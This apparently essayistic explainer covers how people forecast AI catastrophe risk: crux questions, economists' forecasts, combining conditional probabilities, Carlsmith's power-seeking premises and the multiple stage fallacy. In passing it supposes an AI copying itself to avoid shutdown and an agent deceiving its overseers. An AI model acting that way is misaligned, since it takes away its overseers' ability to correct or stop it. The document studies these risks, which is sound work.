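Factual claims make up well over a third of what the guests say but less than a fifth of their root disagreements. Most of these disagreements are about what will happen and what causes what. Values matter less, which agrees with the result of an adversarial collaboration between forecasters worried about AI risk and sceptics.

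The share for definitions may be small because an argument that AI is dangerous may not use the word "AGI" at all. The word causes trouble in timelines because a date for AGI depends directly on what it means. Guests also left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them.

One example compares Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two AI researchers whom Field cites as opposite extremes, with risk estimates of practically zero and 99%. LeCun argues that developers can manage the risks through gradual improvement and countermeasures. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence for ever, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between these arguments, but only three roots:

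- Will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Could a large number of well-behaved AIs make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (causal)
- People have usually found countermeasures to new dangers. Does that pattern apply when there is no second chance? (factual)

The remaining four disagreements all come from the forecast. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on how gradual progress will be, five of the seven would disappear.

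Most pairs of arguments have fewer disagreements than this one, and a smaller share of those disagreements are derivative. In the existential-risk debate, the models found at least one disagreement in 7,477 pairs of contradictory arguments. These pairs had 19,499 disagreements, of which 12,761 were roots, for an average of about 2.6 disagreements per pair, including 1.7 roots. Two people with opposing arguments may therefore need to settle only one or two questions, which is encouraging for anyone looking for a double crux.

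However, different pairs of people may need different questions. Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the mechanism they rely on, and found 38 mechanisms on one side of the existential-risk debate and 32 on the other. The most common pessimistic mechanism, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans, appeared in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, only about an eighth of the pessimistic arguments. The most common optimistic one, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, appeared in ten arguments. A questionnaire meant for everyone would have to include far more questions than any one pair needs.

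The researchers then summarised all 70 mechanisms as a single contrast between design and emergence. One side sees AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, while the other sees it as a process whose abilities and failures they can't foresee. This is close to Field's division between tools and agents, though the two studies used very different material. But Koçak and colleagues matched the two sides' mechanisms by hand, based on their own understanding of them. The contrast is a reasonable summary of the debate, but they didn't show that it causes the other disagreements.

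The type of disagreement also varies with the subject. In the podcast's debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were forecasts, mostly about whether new jobs will replace the old ones as they have in the past. In its debate about AI companions, a third of all disagreements were about values. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, for instance, didn't dispute that talking to an AI could make people less lonely, but he still preferred human company. A short list written for the debate about extinction would leave out much of what divides people on companionship.

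Language models did nearly all of this work. For each task, DeepSeek and Claude worked independently and GPT-4.1 made the final decision. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. Their review didn't cover the later step, in which the models labelled disagreements as roots. Those labels are judgements about how two arguments fit together, and they don't show that LeCun would drop five objections if he changed one forecast.

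The arguments also come from a single podcast, whose host chose the guests. Some of the interviews are eight years old, and most of the people compared were never in the same conversation. Talking to each other might have resolved some of their disagreements and revealed others.

### The pace of progress or its effects

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. He attributed the spread mainly to a single question, how fast AI capabilities will improve: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists who expected the same technology would make much the same forecast.

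Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), using a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, who forecast several features of the US economy for 2030 and 2050. The economists gave overall forecasts as well as forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate 47% and rapid 14%.

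Economists' forecasts can vary because each economist is unsure or because they disagree with one another. The uncertainty or disagreement may be about the pace of AI progress or about the effects of AI at a given pace. Karger and colleagues divided the variance, a standard measure of spread, among these sources.

| Forecast | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about pace |
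|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

The economists disagreed about the pace of progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But their median forecasts for annual growth up to 2030 were 2.0% if progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point, someone who raises its probability from 6.7% to 20% should raise their overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. The middle half of the overall forecasts ran from 2.0% to 3.0%, so most of that spread must come from something other than disagreement about pace.

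For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same change in probability would add more than 3.5 points. The pace of progress is a crux for that person but hardly matters to an economist who expects 3.3%. The answer to one question therefore determines whether another is a crux, which is the kind of interaction Mowshowitz had in mind.

Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, which biases the calculation towards its conclusion, because any disagreement about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about effects. The bias is probably too small to matter. Even if half of the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, the 0.6-point difference in expected growth would account for only about 4% of the variance, compared with the 16.1% in the table.

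Another problem is that the rapid scenario combines progress in research, writing, software and robotics. Two economists could picture different machines when they forecast its effects, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. Their written explanations suggest that most of those who departed from the description expected faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than the scenario described. Karger and colleagues also left out between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the answers were inconsistent with one another.

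Cunningham could still be right about the published estimates, which include more extreme views than the survey did. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach 18% annual growth by assuming that AI can do all work within 20 years. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest, assumes that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. But even that figure depends on costs as well as AI's capabilities, because he multiplied the estimated share of tasks that AI could help with (20%) by the share of those that companies could profitably automate (23%).

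The highest estimate, 30%, comes from a model whose lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect such growth within ten years. Some of the range in Cunningham's table is therefore due to differences between models and would remain even if all the forecasters agreed.

Disagreement about AI's effects doesn't come down to one question either. Economists who agree about the pace of AI still disagree about how quickly businesses will adopt it, how long productivity will take to rise afterwards, how many new jobs will appear and how governments will respond. Tawil and Shenk both treat adoption as a major dispute, but Tawil combines it with AI progress in one question, while Shenk makes it a separate question.

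About four-fifths of the variance in the growth forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty, compared with half across all the questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. A list of questions about growth might therefore be more useful for improving an individual economist's forecast than for resolving disagreements between economists.

### When answers come in bundles

Answers may be correlated because one supports another. For example, someone who believes that future AIs will have no goals has a reason to believe that people can always turn them off. Both answers may instead come from a general picture of AI as ordinary software, or from years of reading the same authors. The correlation could be the same in each case, but the effect of changing one answer would be very different.

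Suppose a respondent agrees with all three statements in Field's tool cluster, and then learns that an AI has copied itself to another computer to avoid being switched off. If they were confident that people overstate the risks because they believed the off switch would work, they will become less confident of both. But if all three answers came from thinking of AI as software, they may call the incident a bug, concede that the off switch doesn't always work, and keep their other two answers. A more serious incident might change how they think of AI, and then all their answers would shift at once, including those unrelated to off switches.

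A completed questionnaire is hard to interpret because ten reassuring answers might reflect ten separate judgements or a single one repeated. The respondent may not know which, since each answer seems to have its own reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that answers about AI mostly come in bundles. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of interpreting evidence that reinforce one another. Many people have looked for a middle ground between their view and the one in *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because each rests on a different account of how technology affects society. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

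They also found that the two sides disagreed about what the cruxes were. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considered recursive self-improvement a crux and was surprised that they had barely mentioned it. They replied that it was not a crux for them, but this is hard to reconcile with what they later acknowledged, that it would count against their thesis.

Sometimes the two sides understood the same question differently. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution to have produced the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor were using "human ability" to mean what people can do with their tools, including AI, so they didn't think his point about biology applied. A questionnaire that asked whether AI will surpass humans at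 forecasting would record a "yes" and a "no" from people who were answering different questions.

The beliefs in each bundle may still be easier to separate than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic arguments and their safety arguments barely overlap, and that a person can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone could agree that businesses will need decades to make full use of AI and still doubt that people can control a system they haven't aligned.

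## Turning yes, no and it-depends answers into a forecast

A person can answer fifty questions about AI and keep their original risk estimate without checking whether it fits the answers. To check, they have to turn each answer into a probability and combine the probabilities. This is harder when the answers depend on one another, as answers that tend to occur together usually do.

### What each answer asserts

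A "yes" usually means only that a person thinks something is more likely than not. Two people can both say "yes" when asked whether AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2040, even if one thinks it is 55% likely and the other 99%.

Several weak yeses can imply that the final outcome is unlikely. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events in a row, and a person gives each one a 60% chance if the earlier ones have happened. They would answer "yes" at every step, but the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

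To turn "It depends on whether computing power is the bottleneck" into a forecast, a person also has to say how likely each case is and what they expect in each. Suppose they think a fast takeoff is 20% likely if computing power is the bottleneck and 60% likely if it isn't. If they consider the two cases equally probable, their forecast is 40%. Someone who says "it depends" but can't name anything that would change their answer probably means "I don't know".

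Agreement scales have a different problem, which is that their ratings can't be turned into probabilities. Field's respondents rated statements from 1 to 5, which was enough to compare groups. But a 4 for "people generally overstate catastrophic risks" could mean that someone is fairly sure people exaggerate a lot, or certain that they exaggerate a little.

Probabilities make it easier to notice when answers conflict. In November 2020, LessWrong readers gave their probabilities for a series of questions about AGI. One respondent gave a 53% chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, and a 93% chance if the existing community of alignment researchers did nothing more. Another reader worked out that these answers implied a 43% chance that the community would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen (1 − 53/93), but only a 7% chance that things would turn out well for any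 other reason, such as AI developers solving the problem themselves. The respondent replied that both answers had been quick guesses, stood by the 7%, and conceded that the 53% might be too optimistic. A yes-or-no poll would have hidden this conflict, because both answers would have been "yes".

But numerical answers don't fix a badly worded question. The poll asked whether "world GDP growth" would double within four years, which would happen if the growth rate rose from 0.5% to 1%. The organiser had meant the size of the world economy, and added corrected questions after a reader pointed out the mistake.

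### From answers to a total

The rule for combining answers is the law of total probability. If C is any event that may or may not happen, then

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe given C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe given not C)

The rule also works with more than two cases, as long as exactly one of them will turn out to be true.

Suppose a reader starts with a risk estimate of 3%, which covers only catastrophes from AI that can do AI research and arrives by 2040. The reader then answers four questions:

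1. Will research-capable AI arrive by 2040? Yes, with a probability of 70%.
2. If it arrives, will takeoff be fast? It depends on whether computing power is the bottleneck. The chance is 20% if it is and 60% if it isn't.
3. Will computing power be the bottleneck? The odds are even, so the overall chance of a fast takeoff is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%.
4. Will there be a catastrophe? The chance is 30% after a fast takeoff and 8% after a slow one.

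If research-capable AI arrives, the risk is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 8% = 16.8%. It has a 70% chance of arriving, so the total risk is 0.7 × 16.8%, or about 11.8%.

The same numbers show how the total would change if the reader learned one of the answers:

| What the reader learns | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.7 × (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 8%) | 11.8% |
| Any takeoff will be fast | 0.7 × 30% | 21% |
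| Any takeoff will be slow | 0.7 × 8% | 5.6% |
| Computing power is the bottleneck | 0.7 × (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 8%) | 8.7% |
| Computing power is not the bottleneck | 0.7 × (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 8%) | 14.8% |

Learning how fast takeoff will be is more valuable than learning about the bottleneck, because the bottleneck affects the risk only by making a fast takeoff more or less likely.

The reader now has two estimates, 3% and 11.8%, and has to revise the first or change some of the answers. Changing only the answer about takeoff is not enough, because the risk is still 5.6% even if a slow takeoff is certain. To keep the 3%, the reader could lower the chance that research-capable AI arrives by 2040 from 70% to about 18%, or lower the risk from such AI, averaged over fast and slow takeoffs, from 16.8% to about 4.3%. If neither change seems believable, the 3% was probably too low.

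When their answers conflict, people often revise whichever one they gave last. One respondent to the LessWrong poll noticed that the answers to three of its questions mathematically determined the answer to a fourth. The respondent's intuitive answer to the fourth was 41%, but the arithmetic gave 47.6%, so the respondent entered 47.6%. Another reader objected that the order of the questions was accidental and gave no reason to trust the first three answers more than the last. It would be better to adjust all four until they were consistent, while keeping each as plausible as possible. Similarly, the reader with the 3% estimate might settle on 7% and lower several answers a little. These changes might not make the reader's world model more accurate.

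### Two mistakes with the same numbers

A reader might round "it depends" down to "no" because 40% is less than half. The calculation would then include only slow takeoffs and give 5.6%, less than half the correct total. Fast takeoffs are less likely but account for most of the risk.

The other mistake is to multiply answers as if they were independent. If the AI arrives, the chance of a fast takeoff is 40% and the chance of catastrophe after a fast takeoff is 30%, so the chance of both is 0.4 × 30% = 12%. Multiplying the 40% by the 16.8% overall chance of catastrophe gives 6.7%, which is wrong because the 16.8% is an average over fast and slow takeoffs.

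The same mistake gives 10.1% for a slow takeoff with a catastrophe, when the right figure is 4.8%. The two wrong figures still add up to 16.8%, so the reader can't spot the mistake by checking the total. But they would conclude that most of the risk comes from slow takeoffs, when about 71% of it comes from fast ones, and might prepare for the wrong problem.

### One person's answers, a year apart

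In June 2025, Robins worked through a real list this way in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. The list came from Liron Shapira, who hosts a series of debates about AI doom. Shapira names 11 claims and argues that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Robins admitted reaching earlier estimates mostly through "vibes".

Robins had to reword several of the claims before answering them. In "AGI isn't coming soon", Robins changed "soon" to "by 2040" and gave the claim a 15% chance. "We have a safe AI development process" became a prediction that people would identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over (20%). Another claim seemed to repeat that one, so Robins skipped it. Robins split "AI won't try to conquer the universe" into three possibilities. The most powerful AI might have no goals of its own (2%), be aligned by default (40%), or be misaligned but uninterested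 in expanding (8%). Only one of these can be true, so Robins added them and got 50%.

Together the answers implied a 37.5% chance of doom. This seemed far too high to Robins, who reduced it to 2.76% for three reasons, including that superforecasters gave much lower estimates and that AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. Robins later gave the figure as 3.38%.

By mid-2026 Robins had changed some of the answers, and they now implied 42.2%. But the final estimate had risen much further, as the title *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) announces. If Robins had adjusted the 42.2% as heavily as the year before, the result would have been only about 4%. Nearly all of the increase came from a new way of combining the answers with other people's opinions. Robins dropped two of the three reasons for reducing the estimate and gave a 60% weight to the superforecasters' median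 of 0.88%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins called the 60% largely arbitrary and acknowledged that a logarithmic adjustment was also possible. The type of adjustment matters even more than the weight. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same 60% weight gives about 5%. Someone who publishes a total should therefore also publish the answers and the rule that turns them into that total.

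### A diagram of linked answers

The reader's questions in the invented example form a simple chain, in which the bottleneck affects takeoff and takeoff affects the risk. The connections in the wider debate are more complicated, and *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) shows them in a diagram. Its boxes contain disputed hypotheses, and arrows marked "Yes", "No" or "Defer" lead to the other hypotheses, scenarios and research approaches that each answer favours.

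One crux is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent that pursues its goals without limit. Someone who answers "yes" has more reason to expect that a catastrophic failure would be very hard to recognise in advance, since such a system might deceive its overseers. That supports research that aims for near-proof that a system is aligned. Someone who answers "no" might instead expect many specialised AI services, and put more trust in correcting mistakes along the way. "Defer" is for people who think nobody should answer until researchers have a clearer idea of what an agent is. Unlike those who answer "it depends", they doubt whether the question makes sense yet.

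The diagram can also expose answers that don't fit together. Some researchers hope to use trial and error to make AI accept correction. Cottier and Shah point out that this assumes plenty of opportunity to run experiments and fix errors, and therefore no sudden jump in capability. Someone who expects such a jump needs a separate reason to rely on that approach.

The arrows stand for "soft relations, not absolute logical implications", so they show which answers should change together but not by how much. To turn the diagram into a forecast, a person would need probabilities for the combinations of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations, so anyone who builds such a model has to leave out most of the weaker connections.

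Cottier and Shah also left things out of their diagram. When a reader proposed moving an arrow, one of them replied that the suggested connection wasn't strong enough for the diagram's "clutter budget". The same author was no longer sure why the original arrow was there, only a few months after drawing it. Another reader noted that the diagram left out deliberate misuse of AI and non-technical questions, such as whether AI researchers will be careful without outside pressure.

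### Carlsmith's six premises

A single chain is much easier to calculate than a web. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He estimated the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, so he could multiply them. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters for their own probabilities, and Carlsmith (2023) published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

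The premises are about AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

| Premise (shortened) | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running total | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% |
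| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
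| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's total was therefore about 5%. He thought it should probably be a percentage point or two higher, because AI could also take over in ways that don't fit all six premises. For example, someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

The superforecasters put the overall risk at 1%, lower than Carlsmith's estimate, even though they considered the first three premises more likely than he did. Their medians for those premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their lower total comes from the last three premises, above all the fifth, where they gave 5% and he gave 40%. Neither comparing the totals nor debating timelines would have revealed that disagreement.

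They also disagreed about whether the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considered this largely an ethical question, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on ethics. He lowered his confidence only somewhat in response to the results. Their written arguments had not changed his views much, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than his.

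By then his own estimate had gone up. In May 2022 he added a note to the report that put the risk at more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising the first five by no more than 11 percentage points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would be enough to take the total from 5% to 10%. Someone could therefore double their estimate without changing any answer from "no" to "yes".

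Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, to see whether the number of steps affected the result. He gave 65% to the systems becoming possible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to a catastrophe following. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer version because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. With an 80% chance of strong incentives, the two figures imply only a 15% chance that alignment would be much harder if the incentives were weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%).

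The three-premise version comes to about 4.6%. It should give at least as high a total as the longer one, because it requires less, but the difference is too small to matter. The close match is only weak evidence that the number of steps has no effect, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to make the two versions agree.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Some critics think estimates like Carlsmith's are almost bound to be too low. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for US president, and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% for all six. By the time Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while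 prediction markets gave 74%.

Yudkowsky blamed three errors. The first is to estimate each stage without assuming that the earlier ones went through. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his estimated chances in the fifth should go up. Even people who know this tend not to adjust enough, because imagining a surprise affects them less than living through one. The second is to treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. The third is to choose moderate probabilities for every stage. A person who is reluctant to go above 80% for any stage will give at most 11% to an event with ten stages, however likely it is. A motivated sceptic can lower the final probability further by adding stages.

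*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue, shows how quickly the third error grows. One character imagines an opponent who takes a claim that deserves a probability of 90% and divides it into two dozen smaller claims that must all be true. If a listener gives each one 95% and multiplies, the product is only 29%. To get back to 90%, the listener would have to give each one about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident.

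Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in his original post had explained. He had looked for ways around the stages and found none that seemed likely enough to matter. He conceded that his first version had too many entries for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, but he had since corrected this.

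Kaufman also agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages as true. One commenter gave an example from Kaufman's estimate, in which a frozen person was unlikely to stay safely frozen for long enough. If someone did, the reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. More scientists would then be working on how to revive people, so the later stages would be more likely too. A forecaster with thirty stages would have to think through such explanations for each one.

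When someone's forecasts about AI keep failing, the explanation might be that other people have a better world model. Suppose a sceptic doubts Carlsmith's first three premises, and then all three come true. The sceptic has learned something about AI, and also that the people who expected these events were right three times in a row. The sceptic should now give more weight to those people's opinion of the fourth premise, even without understanding their reasons for it.

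It is still valid to multiply conditional probabilities. A commenter on the dialogue joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the rule itself is false. The rule is a theorem, and the mistakes are in the numbers people put into it. Kaufman pointed out that businesses often estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. These are better tests than a single surprising election, though businesses have past data for each step and nobody has any for an AI takeover.

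Carlsmith had already listed much the same biases in his report, and answered that an argument with very few premises has its own bias, because it can hide how many things have to be true.

Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly whether their multiplied figures differed from the estimates they would otherwise have given. Their overall estimate was 1%, but their median answers multiply to only 0.2%. This gap doesn't necessarily support Yudkowsky, because it could appear even if every forecaster were perfectly consistent. Suppose three people answer two questions. The first says 90% and 20%, the second says 20% and 90%, and the third says 20% to both. The median answer to each question is 20%, which multiplies to 4%, but the median of their individual totals is 18%. Testing whether multiplying lowers estimates requires comparing each person's multiplied figure with the estimate that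 person would otherwise have given.

The choice of which outcome to break into stages matters at least as much. Nate Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5%, but in his 2021 comments on the report he called that number "much too low". As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring six conditions, whereas Soares thinks any one of several conditions could cause it. On Soares's view, survival is the outcome to break into many stages. If six things must all go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 74%.

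*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that this reasoning can go wrong in the same ways. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 5%, the combined chance of disaster is 40%. If the right figure for each route was 1%, the combined chance should have been less than 10%. The character in the dialogue makes a similar complaint about a pessimist who says that two dozen things will change once AI becomes more powerful than people, and that safety measures must survive every one of them. The changes are not two dozen separate chances to fail if the same good design would handle most of them.

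A person can test their estimate by making it twice, once from the steps that lead to catastrophe and once from the steps that lead to safety. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. If they add up to 60% or 140%, at least one of the lists contains an error of this kind.

### Answers that cover a range of dates

Questions about dates are especially hard to answer with yes or no, because most forecasters consider a wide range of dates possible. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the single most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. If a questionnaire had asked him for one year, he could have defended 2028 or 2030, but neither answer would have shown that his range extended past 2050.

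Two people with the same range may even seem to disagree if they stress different parts of it. One might say that such AI could arrive within three years, because that possibility is the most urgent, while the other says that it will more likely take ten or twenty.

Using a range of dates also changes the calculation when the risk depends on the date. Suppose the reader in the invented example divides the 70% chance of research-capable AI by 2040 into 30% by the end of 2030 and 40% in the following decade. The reader puts the risk at 28% if it arrives early, because there will be less time to prepare, and at 8.4% if it arrives later. The total is 0.3 × 28% + 0.4 × 8.4%, which is 11.8% as before. If the reader had treated the median date, around 2035, as certain, the total would have been 8.4%.

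The reader can also use the range to update the forecast if nothing happens. If research-capable AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the reader can rule out the early cases, which leaves a 40 in 70 chance, or 57%, that it will arrive by 2040. The estimate then falls to 0.57 × 8.4%, or about 4.8%, without the reader changing their mind about anything.

People can also give ranges for probabilities, but these are harder to combine. When Carlsmith multiplied his low figures for all six premises, he got about 1%, and with his high figures he got about 40%. He also drew a figure for each premise at random from its range and multiplied the results. This gave a narrower spread, because high draws for some premises tend to cancel out low draws for others. But it missed some of the correlations between premises. For example, if he is too optimistic about how well people can control software, his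 figures for the third, fourth and fifth premises may all be too low, and those errors won't cancel out.

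## Why answering questions one at a time might change a model

The reader whose answers implied an 11.8% risk learned nothing new about AI by doing the arithmetic. Every number was the reader's own, yet the total came to almost four times the original 3%. If an exercise like this changes a person's world model, it does so by making them look again at beliefs they already hold. The argument that it can do this has four premises:

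1. A person's overall forecast rests on answers that they have never made explicit.
2. Their separate answers are at least as good as their overall judgement.
3. Comparing the two exposes gaps and contradictions.
4. The person then repairs the model, and doesn't merely defend the old conclusion.

No published study seems to have tested the whole argument by having people work through a list like Mowshowitz's on their own and then checking whether their models improved. Psychologists have tested parts of it, mostly with more ordinary topics such as zippers, taxes and hospital patients.

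### Where a forecast comes from

Some forecasts rest on unstated answers to crux questions. Someone might put the risk at 2% because they assume that people would notice a dangerous AI and switch it off, without having asked who would notice or how. But other people base their forecasts on the median of a survey, the opinion of a friend who works in AI, or a general impression that alarming predictions rarely come true.

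People can't easily tell which kind of forecast they have. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, they may believe they know things they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI. A person who has read a dozen essays about takeoff may feel they have a model of it when they mostly know where to find one.

People can check what their forecast depends on by making conditional forecasts, which *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* treats as the key to drawing out experts' models and comparing one person's model with another's. Suppose someone's estimate stays at 2% whether or not they assume an escaped AI could copy itself, but would rise to 20% if their friend changed her mind. Their forecast depends on the friend's opinion rather than on any answer about escaped AIs.

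Such a person builds a model while answering the questions, which may be worth doing. But if their answers conflict with their forecast, the conflict is harder to interpret. The friend may know more than the person could work out in an evening, in which case the borrowed 2% is better than the total that the answers imply.

### Breaking an estimate into parts

Whether separate answers beat a single judgement depends on the question. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some estimated each quantity directly. Others estimated several components, chosen by the researchers so that multiplying them would give the answer. For example, a person could estimate the number of car accidents in a year by multiplying the number of drivers by the number of accidents per driver. The table shows how far off the typical estimate was for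 six of the quantities. An error of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the correct answer.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error of direct estimates | Error of estimates from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
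| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Breaking up the problem improved estimates for five of the six very large quantities, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. It worsened estimates for three of the four smaller quantities, though only the result for Argentine immigrants was significant. People had been just as unsure about each component of that problem as about the total, so splitting it didn't help. Errors in the same direction also compound, so overestimating two components by 20% each makes their product 44% too high.

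MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that people should break up a problem only if they are very unsure of the answer, and preferably if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Forecasts about AI are very uncertain, but their parts are often no easier to estimate. For example, whether alignment must work on the first try is no easier to judge than whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who is too hopeful about one question is also probably too hopeful about the next.

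These experiments were about quantities, but a crux questionnaire is mostly about probabilities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) is closer to the method the reader used. Business students judged 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by estimating how likely an answer was given different outcomes of a related event. The experimenters then combined these conditional estimates mathematically. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, and they varied less when the students took the questionnaire again. Combining several numbers evened out random errors and made the results less extreme. Less extreme estimates help overconfident people, but they would make a forecaster who correctly says 0.1% less accurate.

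*Divide and conquer* (1993) reports another experiment, which found no benefit. People gave ranges for quantities from an almanac, and splitting the quantities into components made neither their best guesses nor their ranges more accurate. Instead of tending to guess too low, they tended to guess too high. It made no difference whether the experimenters or the participants chose the components, which is a small reason to think that people might do as well with their own list of questions as with somebody else's.

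In a 2006 review, Lawrence and colleagues found few studies that compared forecasts built from parts with forecasts made as a whole. The blogger niplav (2024) quotes the review and reports testing GPT-4 on 100 questions from Metaculus. GPT-4 scored −0.206 when it multiplied conditional probabilities and −0.439 when it answered directly (closer to zero is better). niplav had been 75% confident of the opposite result, and now thinks that multiplying does push forecasts towards zero, but that the clearer thinking it encourages matters more. However, the instructions for direct forecasts allowed GPT-4 to write only a number, so it may have done better when multiplying simply because it could reason in writing before it answered.

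### Spelling out possibilities

Critics of Carlsmith's method say that dividing a catastrophe into necessary steps makes it look too unlikely. Listing the different ways something could happen tends to make it look more likely. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. They argued that a description that lists specific possibilities usually seems more likely than a general description of the same event, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and draws attention to the ones they knew about.

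Experts are affected too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same options plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The total probability of everything except the first two diagnoses should have been the same in both groups, but it averaged 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one, because the doctors given the long list saw more alternatives to it.

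In a second experiment, 52 doctors read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%.

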